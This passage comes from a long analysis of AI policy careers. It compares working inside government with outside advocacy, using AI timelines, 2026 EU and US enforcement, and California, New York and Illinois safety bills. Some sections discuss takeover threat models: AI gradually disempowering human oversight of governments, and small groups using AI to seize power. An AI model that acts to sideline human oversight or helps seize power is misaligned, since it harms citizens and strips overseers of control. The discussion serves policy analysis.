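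The objection doesn't necessarily favour avoiding government, though. Suppose windows still open every two years, and a junior official can use 3% of them and a senior official 30%. A newcomer who works from 2027 to 2031 would use 0.075 windows on average, while a senior official in post from 2039 to 2043 would use 0.75. If a window were worth the same at either date, the ten-year climb would do better as long as the newcomer had more than a 10% chance of both reaching the senior post and finding that officials still had important decisions to make.

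Under Levin's leverage weights, which favour early work, the newcomer's total rises to 0.135 and the senior official's falls to 0.25, so the chance needed to justify the climb rises sharply to 54%. People who think crises favour senior officials therefore still have to decide when the important crises will come. If they expect them by 2030, this suggests that experienced people from law, security or business should move into AI policy now, as Kupor and Michael did from business, and that beginners should expect to help them.

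### Bad policy made quickly

Measures that careful debate would have stopped can also pass during a policy window. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included many powers that the Justice Department had already wanted. The National Security Agency later relied on one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise this. Kingdon's theory predicts this kind of result, since a ready proposal has an advantage whether or not it is good.

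So far, critics of the 2026 measures have mostly said that they do too little. House Democrats questioned whether the task force would produce concrete protections, and one, Lori Trahan, said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The White House said the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, though the group's reported charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report breaches.

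Rushed appointments and giving one person several jobs have also caused problems. Trump's aides announced in mid-November that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would become acting national cyber director in place of Sean Cairncross. A few days later, an official explained that she couldn't serve in an acting capacity while awaiting confirmation for the permanent post, MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports. Clayton took the acting job instead, in addition to running the intelligence agencies and chairing the task force. He and Cairncross had been due to jointly lead the work of carrying out the accord.

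Engineers would learn from a frank incident report what failed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would also learn what the company knew and when. If companies respond by writing less, the government could receive many reports but learn little from them. Someone who had worked out how to protect honest reporting without shielding companies from liability for negligence would have been very useful in October, and the question will still matter if Congress takes up a mandatory scheme.

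Congress may provide the next opening. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate AI companies. Investigations need staff, and the majority party usually gets the larger share of a committee's staff budget, so Democratic offices should be hiring around the time the new Congress meets in January 2027. The task force's report on AI risks is due about a month later. If the 23-year-old is a Democrat and gets one of those jobs, she would probably start by preparing questions for witnesses. She could also have a two-page proposal on incident reporting ready to offer when her boss needs an amendment.

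## Whether governments stay decisive during and after the arrival of transformative AI

A staffer who gets an amendment on incident reporting into a 2027 bill uses her influence while humans still direct most AI research. The 23-year-old working up through the ranks would become senior only in 2039, and the case against that path rests on the assumption that influence gained so late is worth little. Its value depends on how much governments will still decide by then.

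The answer may differ between three periods. The run-up lasts until companies fully automate AI research. The transition lasts from then until AI has changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The third period is the years after that, when people live with the result. She will take up her senior post in 2039. If companies automate AI research in 2027 and the transition takes five years, she will start seven years after it ends. If they automate it in 2038, she will start a year into the transition. If they automate it in 2050, she will have eleven years in the post before the transition begins.

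People who have written about this hold four broad positions. Some of them say little about one period or another, so parts of this table are inferences from their arguments:

| Position | Run-up | Transition | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies decide | Governments react slowly | Companies choose how fast to go and what to release | Governments adapt to what companies have built |
| States take control | Companies lead until something frightens officials | Security officials direct the work, perhaps through contractors | Governments keep the military uses and companies pursue the civilian ones |
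| Officials keep authority in name only | Agencies start to delegate work to AI | Officials rely on advice they can't check | AI systems, or a few people who control them, make the real decisions |
| AI remakes government | Lawmakers should avoid ambitious rules | New institutions replace old procedures | Politicians set goals and automated agencies carry them out |

### Companies decide and governments follow

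In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Campos, posting as simeon_c, took this view of the years before 2030 because he thought governments and voters move too slowly.

A reader who questioned Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, about government careers gave a reason companies might stay in the lead that doesn't depend on speed. Governments had to master nuclear technology to get nuclear weapons, the reader argued, but they can buy AI weapons from contractors. Beyond military power, countries compete mostly through their economies, and a government that wants growth will get more of it by backing domestic AI companies than by building AI itself. On this view, officials could fully understand the stakes and still leave companies in the lead.

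Garfinkel was nonetheless fairly positive about government careers. He expected governments to become much more active if serious security threats emerged, and thought they were unlikely to stay passive if safety failures grew more damaging. Private companies also can't provide some remedies alone, such as binding safety rules, international agreements and enormous spending on research. He concluded that governments would really matter in most scenarios where AI governance work turns out to be very useful.

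That conclusion is narrower than a forecast that governments will be decisive. Suppose that in half of possible futures, nobody outside a few company boardrooms could have changed the outcome. No policy career achieves anything in those futures, so the 23-year-old can leave them out when she compares policy careers. She then needs to know how the other half divides between futures where officials could have helped and futures where only people working with the companies could. Campos would put more of them in the company group if AGI comes early, while Garfinkel would put most in the government group.

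### States take control as the stakes become clear

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than literal nationalisation, with AI companies and cloud providers more or less "voluntarily" merging their efforts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

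Aschenbrenner gave several reasons. He argued that companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies. He also thought no chief executive should have sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world, while courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments. And once AI is improving itself, somebody will have to decide quickly whether to delay a training run over ambiguous safety tests, even though China may have stolen the last model. He thought ordinary regulation was far too slow for such choices.

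He cited COVID and the atomic bomb as evidence that governments can move fast. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The bomb effort took longer to get going. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months before the full effort began in December 1941.

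The bomb is an imperfect comparison because AI companies already have hundreds of millions of customers, and there was no comparable nuclear industry in 1941. The US government could still find legal grounds to take over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel private companies, might allow it. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

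States can also direct a technology without owning it, as they have with cyber weapons. Campos's critic, who drew that comparison, thought states might do the same with AI before 2030, without anything like the Apollo programme. Campos partly agreed, but this worried him because he thought states would mostly back companies to go faster.

If Aschenbrenner is right, some senior posts will be worth far more than others. An official in defence, intelligence or energy who held a clearance and had worked with the companies could end up working on the project, while an equally senior official in the labour department might learn of it only when the public does. The 23-year-old would therefore need to guess which department will matter, as well as whether government will.

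### Officials keep their authority in name only

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept that governments will keep their legal powers but doubt that humans will keep control of governments. They argue that states serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. They think this need may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

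AI could weaken people's influence over their governments in three ways. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, governments will get most of their revenue from AI profits and lose a reason to invest in people's health and education. If machines do the policing and fighting, governments won't need soldiers or officers to agree to their orders, and they can detect and stop a protest before it grows. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, people may no longer understand the rules that bind them.

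Humans could lose influence over government without anyone planning it. Countries will adopt AI to save money, to get more predictable administrators and to keep up with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think that democratic processes might formally continue while politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Human oversight boards might still meet but need other AI systems to review AI decisions. In their extreme case, agencies come to treat human input as a source of error or a security risk and remove it.

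They compare this future with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, takes the comparison too far by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for generous public services. Saudi Arabia better illustrates how a government can look after people without giving them a say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and remains one.

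The Norwegian case suggests that institutions can last if people build them before the money arrives. The token-tax paper similarly concludes that legislatures must pass these taxes before governments lose the incentive to care. If so, influence before transformative AI arrives matters more than influence afterwards. But if the decline is gradual, officials would also have many years to slow it, for example by keeping humans in charge of police units or by requiring that people can understand the law. An official who became senior during those years would have plenty to do, even if the decline continued.

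*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because AI companies need electricity, chip factories, courts and investors. If AI badly damaged the economy and the state, its own progress might stall. Such a breakdown would bring back the emergencies in which governments act, though they might not act wisely.

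Control could also disappear suddenly. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. In their summary, they point out that even dictators rely on other people today, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. AI that surpassed top experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove that need. A single government project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted would put such AI under one chain of command, which might protect against reckless companies but make a coup easier.

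Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Officials can do all of this before the transition. After a successful coup, the new rulers would largely decide how much influence a senior post carried.

### AI remakes government itself

Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that there was an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, but he wanted governments to hold off on most regulation. He argued that rules create path dependency, and that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to choose the right ones. He also saw little sense in extending existing institutions when AGI might make new kinds possible.

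Ball thought the American state could shrink towards its 18th-century size, with politicians making decisions and an automated administration carrying them out. Oversight of AI companies might look like bank supervision. Private bodies would inspect the companies, and the government would charter and audit those bodies. A career spent learning how an agency writes rules and clears them with other departments would lose much of its value in such a system.

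But if lawmakers follow Ball's advice and wait until the technology takes shape, more of the important decisions will come later, when the 23-year-old has more influence. Ball also expects public-records laws, privacy rules and procurement to slow the government's adoption of AI. Agencies that have cut staff can't simply spend the salaries on AI, because AI comes out of a separate IT budget. Old procedures could therefore survive well into the 2030s.

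Ball did support some early measures, such as transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and specific defences against biological and cyber attacks. He opposed a California bill in 2024 but supported its less strict successor in 2025 because new models had impressed him. Someone who shares his view could still find useful policy work in 2027, but would spend less time on large permanent agencies.

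### The record to December 2026

Almost all the evidence so far comes from the run-up, so it tests what each position predicts about that period and very little else.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control.

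The Office started using these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information, one about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then, but he writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it now expects companies to have prepared.

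*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Campaigners were urging European leaders to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves.

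These powers are limited in two ways. The first is political pressure from the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The second is that losing the European market is a weak threat to a company that keeps its best model in-house to do AI research, which is probably how the transition would begin.

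Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which was pressing for enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, the official who decides in early 2027 whether to test a model could have more influence than her successor in 2039. But Touzet was campaigning for early action when she made this prediction.

In the United States, the president created a task force and accepted a voluntary accord, but no federal law has followed the year's alarm. Fortune reports that the task force is supposed to consult widely, including with consumers, religious organisations and the AI companies. On 4 December, the Czech outlet iDNES.cz described its latest meeting with the companies in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?"). The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by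 the end of the year, and wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether they were keeping to the accord. This arrangement looks a little like Ball's private inspectors, except that the government does not charter the reviewers and cannot punish a company for ignoring them.

Trump also says nobody can hold back AI's development. The Justice Department's new task force targets foreign states, criminal groups and companies that break the law, and will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. So the department is organising to protect American AI companies at least as much as to control them.

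The federal government also has influence that doesn't depend on new laws, though. Engadget points out that AI companies still need Trump if they want to keep winning large government contracts. In February, Anthropic said that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models, and that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. A government that can make such a threat is not simply following the companies' lead. But the Pentagon was pushing for weaker safeguards, and more government power should reassure people worried about AI only if officials use it well.

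Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on the need for AI safety measures, and Axios reported a regular dialogue and a new channel for discussing AI incidents. None of these limits what companies in either country may build. The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, but both are still proposals.

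The most direct restraint on AI development in 2026 came from OpenAI. Axios reported that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and the Associated Press reported that in September it paused training and some other uses of its most capable models. No government ordered either pause. Fear of regulation may have contributed, but OpenAI chose the scope of the pauses and could decide when to end them.

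On this evidence, the view that companies make the decisions is the best description of the run-up to transformative AI in the United States. Aschenbrenner's prediction has done worse. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checked his forecasts in May, found that most of his technology forecasts had come true or were on track, but that the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and nobody had used the Defense Production Act to create a national project. His prediction runs to 2028, so it could still come true. Events since May fit it slightly better, because the president put the head of the intelligence services in charge of AI policy. The warnings of Kulveit and colleagues mostly concern later periods, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute them.

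### Scoring Campos's forecast

Campos forecast a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030, which is one of the few predictions about government that people can check. His example of a "strong" measure was forcing companies to isolate their models during training. In the comments, he added rules that every model must follow or tests that it must undergo during training.

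No national government is known to have imposed anything like the first kind of measure. The White House's intervention over Mythos and its export controls on a model restricted who could use AI systems but left companies free to train the next ones. The EU's requirements for the most advanced models come closer to the second kind, but the EU isn't a national government, and Campos made an exception for it. He thought it could plausibly do something ambitious because it is less exposed to voters' daily worries. He doubted that the United States would copy the EU or that the EU's rules would reduce the worst risks from American and British companies.

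By his own standard, the forecast has held up so far. If it resolved today, a common scoring rule would give him 0.09, the squared gap between 70% and 100%. A 50% forecast would score 0.25, and lower is better. But the forecast can't resolve yet because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2030. If it doesn't arrive by then, he will have been neither right nor wrong. A single forecast is also very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

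His reasoning has held up less well than the number he gave. He thought a big enough shift in public opinion would probably take more than seven years. Less than four years later, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to the voter surveys that Uuk cites. The voluntary accord does fit his prediction that governments would do only the minimum needed to satisfy voters.

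The president, rather than voters, is now the main obstacle to a strong American law. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Some lawmakers have proposed an AI "kill switch" law, which might count as strong. It would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that posed a severe risk. The next president would have less than a year to sign such a law before 2030. There is still good reason to keep Campos's forecast at about 70%, and it would most likely fail because a disaster changed the president's mind.

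The forecast gives almost no information about 2039. Campos thought that if AGI came after 2030, there was an 80% chance that some governments would be trying to build it themselves.

### What happens to the official's own job

Individual officials may lose power even if governments keep it. Ball says that while drafting the Action Plan, he asked models to list all the legal powers available on an issue and found them very good at it. He says the young staffers he knows all use AI, often on personal accounts, partly because public-records laws could expose what they type into official ones. Models can write routine clauses of a statute, but they make mistakes when simply told to "write a statute."

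| Task | What AI can do now or probably soon | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding legal powers | List every statute that might apply | Judge which ones a court would accept and a president would use |
| Drafting bills and rules | Write standard clauses and a first version | Find the flaws and negotiate the wording |
| Deciding on licences | Sort applications and recommend answers | Sign the decision and defend it |
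| Appearing before Congress or a court | Prepare the answers | Testify under oath |
| Building agreement between departments | Summarise each side's position | Make promises that others believe |

Of the human tasks in the table, finding flaws in a draft needs a person only until models improve, while signing a decision needs one because of the law. The US Constitution reserves significant federal authority for officers and sets out how the president, courts or department heads appoint them. Congress could let software do much of an agency's work, but making the software an officer would take a constitutional amendment or a very surprising court ruling.

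Legally requiring a human to approve a decision doesn't guarantee that the human makes it. Suppose a licensing official spends an hour on each export application and handles eight a day. Her agency then gives her AI recommendations and raises her quota to 200 a day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. Her signature is still required, but she has little chance of noticing a bad recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change, and it could happen without any newsworthy reform.

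Officials who negotiate would probably keep their influence longer. A Chinese delegation deciding whether to accept inspections would want to know that somebody with authority would stand by the agreement. A senator may take a call from a person she has known for ten years. Ord and Todd expect these skills to last. They take years to acquire, which favours starting early, though not necessarily in government.

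Entry-level government jobs may disappear before senior ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers stop training people for work that they expect machines to do. An agency that expects AI to write its memos in 2031 has little reason to hire people to write them in 2029. Under present rules it can't easily spend the salary money on AI instead, but Congress could change that in a single appropriations bill. If the 23-year-old took the degree, she would apply for her first civil service post in 2029. Starting work in 2027 would avoid some of that risk, though an office that cuts staff may cut its newest people first.

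A government post would stay influential during the transition only if its holder could act quickly enough. If automated research packs five years of progress into one, as Todd suggested it might, a rule that takes eighteen months to finish would come into force after seven and a half years of progress at the old pace, and might regulate systems that nobody used any more. An official who could refuse a licence, suspend a contract or stop a shipment of chips in a day would be much more likely to keep their influence.

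Senior officials can also lose influence when events speed up, because decisions move to the White House. This happened in 2025, when the administration drafted chip-software controls without the export bureau's staff, and again in October 2026, when a handful of people the president already trusted took over AI policy. A bureau head in 2039 might therefore have great influence before transformative AI arrives or during a slow transition, but almost none during a fast one unless someone close to the president knew her.

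### When late influence would be nearly worthless, and when it would be very valuable

A senior post in 2039 would be worth almost nothing if AI had killed or disempowered humanity by then, or if a small group had used AI to take control of the country. It would also be worth little if one company had become too powerful for any government to restrain, or if earlier laws and treaties had permanently settled the main questions. The least dramatic case is the official with the 200 applications, who keeps the title and salary but no longer makes the decisions.

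The post would be very valuable if AI arrived late, or if governments agreed to slow it down. Inspectors who understand both chips and diplomacy would then have to check for years that companies and other countries were complying. The post would also be valuable in a government AI project if she had a clearance and the trust of the people running it. If humans are still in control after the transition, governments will probably have to decide how to share the wealth that AI creates, who may own the most powerful systems and what the police may do with them.

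Climbing the career ladder can be worthwhile even if these futures are less likely than not. Given the earlier break-even value of about 40% for late work, the 23-year-old could be almost 60% sure that late influence would be worthless and still prefer the ladder. This holds only if late influence would otherwise keep its full assumed value and she was certain to reach the senior post.

She can improve those odds through her choice of post. Work on procurement rules that keep several AI suppliers in use, or on limits to automated policing, addresses the dangers that Davidson and Kulveit and their colleagues describe, and it would be useful before transformative AI arrives even if she never became senior. A job on licences or contracts would teach her how to use powers that officials can exercise within a day. General administration in a department that seldom deals with AI companies would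 leave her depending on transformative AI arriving late and on government still working in 2039 much as it does now.

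## Working inside government compared with advocacy and research outside it

Some government officials can stop a shipment of chips in a day, a power no think tank can offer, but newcomers usually wait years for it. Advocates and researchers can start sooner, but their proposals take effect only when someone in government adopts them.

### How each kind of work changes policy

People inside government draft, implement and block policy. A committee staffer writes the definition that determines which companies a bill covers, a governor can refuse to sign the bill, and an agency official turns the law into forms, deadlines and inspections. Much more junior people can sometimes block policy too, such as a department lawyer who warns that a rule wouldn't survive in court.

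People outside government send lawmakers draft wording, press them to act, find experts to testify and write articles that make an idea seem less strange. Some later take government jobs. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, new administrations often recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and a junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into an entry-level political post.

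| | Inside government | Advocacy and research outside |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of entry | Agencies can take months just to answer an application; congressional and state offices are easier to enter | Usually quick, with no clearance or citizenship requirement at many employers |
| Authority | Legal power to write, enforce or block, though juniors have little of it | None, so somebody inside has to agree |
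| Freedom to speak | Staff speak for their boss or agency | Wide, within what employers and donors accept |
| Exposure to elections | Appointees and many staffers lose their jobs when their side loses | Jobs survive, but access may not |
| Risk of doing harm | High, because a mistake can have the force of law | Lower, though a clumsy campaign can make a subject partisan |
| Reversibility | Laws are hard to repeal, executive orders easy | An analyst can correct a report, but not easily a reputation |

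80,000 Hours claims that implementation is often a tighter bottleneck than ideas, which would favour working inside government. By implementation, it means settling the details, winning over other agencies and drafting wording that holds up. It uses the opioid crisis to show that popular regulation can fail. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, mostly aimed at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. This example doesn't quite support the claim, because officials could have carried out those laws perfectly and still missed the fentanyl. Better ideas in 2016 might have helped more than better administration.

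The guide describes the impact of outside work as "lumpy", meaning sometimes very high but sporadic and hard to predict. Andrew Selee, formerly of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, thought most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged by whether governments adopt their policies.

State bill counts give a rough idea of how uneven an advocate's results could be. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count that state lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%. An advocate who backed one bill a year for three years, each with that chance of passing, would have a 31% chance of seeing at least one become law. A good advocate would choose more promising bills than average, but some of those would have passed without her.

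### California's two bills

In California, an outside group that proposes or promotes a bill is called its sponsor, and the lawmaker who introduces it is its author. SB 1047 had three sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, proposed an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire independent auditors every year from 2026.

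The sponsors argued for the bill in public as well as in the legislature. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without believing AI might kill everyone. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the first version created a new state division to enforce the rules, but lawmakers replaced it with a board inside an existing agency. Both chambers passed the bill in August by large margins.

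Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, less than eight months after Wiener introduced it. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

The sponsors' connections had also drawn criticism. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". 80,000 Hours warns people entering government that they might tie AI safety to one ideological camp and make it easier to dismiss, but the sponsors ran into that problem while working outside government.

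After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on regulating the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led it. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The group published its final report in June, and in July Wiener amended the bill to follow it (Encode AI 2025). Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

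The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), another staff analysis, lists what lawmakers gave up to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause harm. In the wording the committee reviewed, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

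The narrower definition probably helps to explain why California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face ten months later fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. This is good evidence that details matter as much as 80,000 Hours thinks, because everyone involved already had the idea of incident reporting and its effect depended on a definition. But more skilful drafting might not have saved the broader definition, because lawmakers narrowed it on purpose to win votes.

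SB 53 also gives some state employees information that advocates can't get. The largest developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and the office must keep them confidential. If companies automate AI research with models they never release, an employee who reads those summaries might learn of a danger before any think tank could.

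### New York and Illinois

Two New York lawmakers, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Bores had studied computer science and worked at the software company Palantir, so the bill had an expert inside the legislature from the start. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it nine and a half months later, on condition that lawmakers amend it to more closely match California's law. Outside groups campaigned on both sides, but some of the most effective may have been the sponsors of the California law, which Hochul used as a model.

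Illinois moved much faster. Lawmakers announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, the Senate passed it 52–5 eight days later, and the House passed it 110–0 the following week. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Outsiders played a large part. A witness from the Secure AI Project told lawmakers that three leading companies had found their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, testified in support, as did Anthropic. Industry lobbyists had urged states to copy one another to create a national standard, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

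Insiders settled the most disputed clause, a requirement for annual independent audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that without national standards, auditors would be making highly subjective judgements. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, consulted the chamber's legal staff, and a working group of lawmakers researched whether enough firms could do the audits. They decided to keep the clause, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Later amendments, some in response to the state's emergency agency, clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect trade secrets.

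Illinois thus became the first state to require such audits every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Outsiders had asked for them in California, but a veto blocked them in 2024 and they were dropped during negotiations in 2025. The outsiders succeeded in Illinois in 2026.

| Bill | Start | Outcome | Time taken | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Under 8 months | Never |
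| SB 53, California | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | Under 9 months | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | 9½ months | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | May 2026 | Signed July 2026 | Under 8 weeks | 2028 |

Lawmaking in Illinois took longer than the eight weeks suggest, because lawmakers started from text that people elsewhere had debated since September 2023. They also delayed the starting date from 2027 to 2028 to get the bill passed. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues forecast, the first Illinois audits will come too late to affect how a company builds it.

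### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The clearest federal case is RAND's reported part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. Jason Matheny, who became RAND's chief executive after working in the Biden administration, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

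Matheny's word "informed" could mean that RAND suggested a clause that survived to the end, or that its reports were among dozens that officials read. He was also speaking to his own organisation, and as its chief executive he had reason to stress its successes. Either way, Bruce Reed and other White House officials chose what to accept. The order came out eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, which was less time than SB 1047 took from Wiener's first outline to the veto. When Trump revoked the order, many of the officials who had joined to carry it out lost their jobs, while RAND's policy success was undone.

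### Ideas, approval and implementation

In the state cases, the longest delays came from getting approval from a governor or enough lawmakers, not from a shortage of ideas or poor administration. SB 1047 included the main ideas, published safety plans and outside audits, from early 2024, and officials had no law to implement until 2026. Outsiders can help win approval through publicity and lobbying, but so can companies and advisers whom the governor trusts. OpenAI's move from opposition to support between 2024 and 2026 probably helped Illinois at least as much as any clever drafting did.

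Implementation could still become the bottleneck now that three states have laws, because someone has to decide whether an auditor is independent, whether a company's safety plan is honest and when to impose a fine. It may therefore be more of a bottleneck in 2028 than it was in 2024.

The cases better support the claim that outside influence is uneven. Advocates for SB 1047 saw it vetoed in 2024, while advocates who did similar work in Illinois in 2026 saw one chamber pass their bill unanimously. Most of the difference came from events outside their control, including public alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model. The 2024 veto also helped the Illinois advocates, because it led to the working group and then to the law that Illinois copied. Someone judging the 2024 campaign that December would have undervalued it.

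Insiders had mixed results too. Wiener's staff lost a year's work to the same veto. All of these bills are famous because they got far, so we can't tell from them how often either kind of work achieves nothing.

### Outside money for inside jobs

Fellowships such as Horizon's combine the two routes. They have drawn criticism since October 2023, when Politico reported that Horizon was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay the salaries of AI fellows working in Congress and federal agencies.

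The Washington Examiner counts nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, with others in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. Good Ventures, which has the same backers as Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Two of Horizon's profiles describe fellows who worked on export controls, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

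Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits Horizon poorly, because its largest known donors are philanthropies, and some of the work they fund aims to restrain the industry. But his general objection applies to charities as well as companies, since either can gain influence that voters know nothing about by paying for staff.

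Horizon replies that host offices direct all of the fellows' work and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism or of export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

The reply, if accurate, rebuts the charge that donors give fellows orders, but not the concern that donors choose which subjects get extra staff. A senator with a free AI expert in the office will probably do more about AI than one without, whatever the expert believes. Banks might well have written his bill anyway, since he had a record of concern about China. His office could provide the best evidence on this, but it has said nothing.

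A donor-funded fellow can have an insider's access within months, but the donor's reputation may affect her next job search. After Senator Ted Cruz's letters about borrowed staff and the dismissal of Collin Burns, who had worked for Anthropic, she should expect some future employers to hold the connection against her. Disclosing who pays her and declining work in which the donor has a direct interest would protect both her and the office.

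### State governments and federal override

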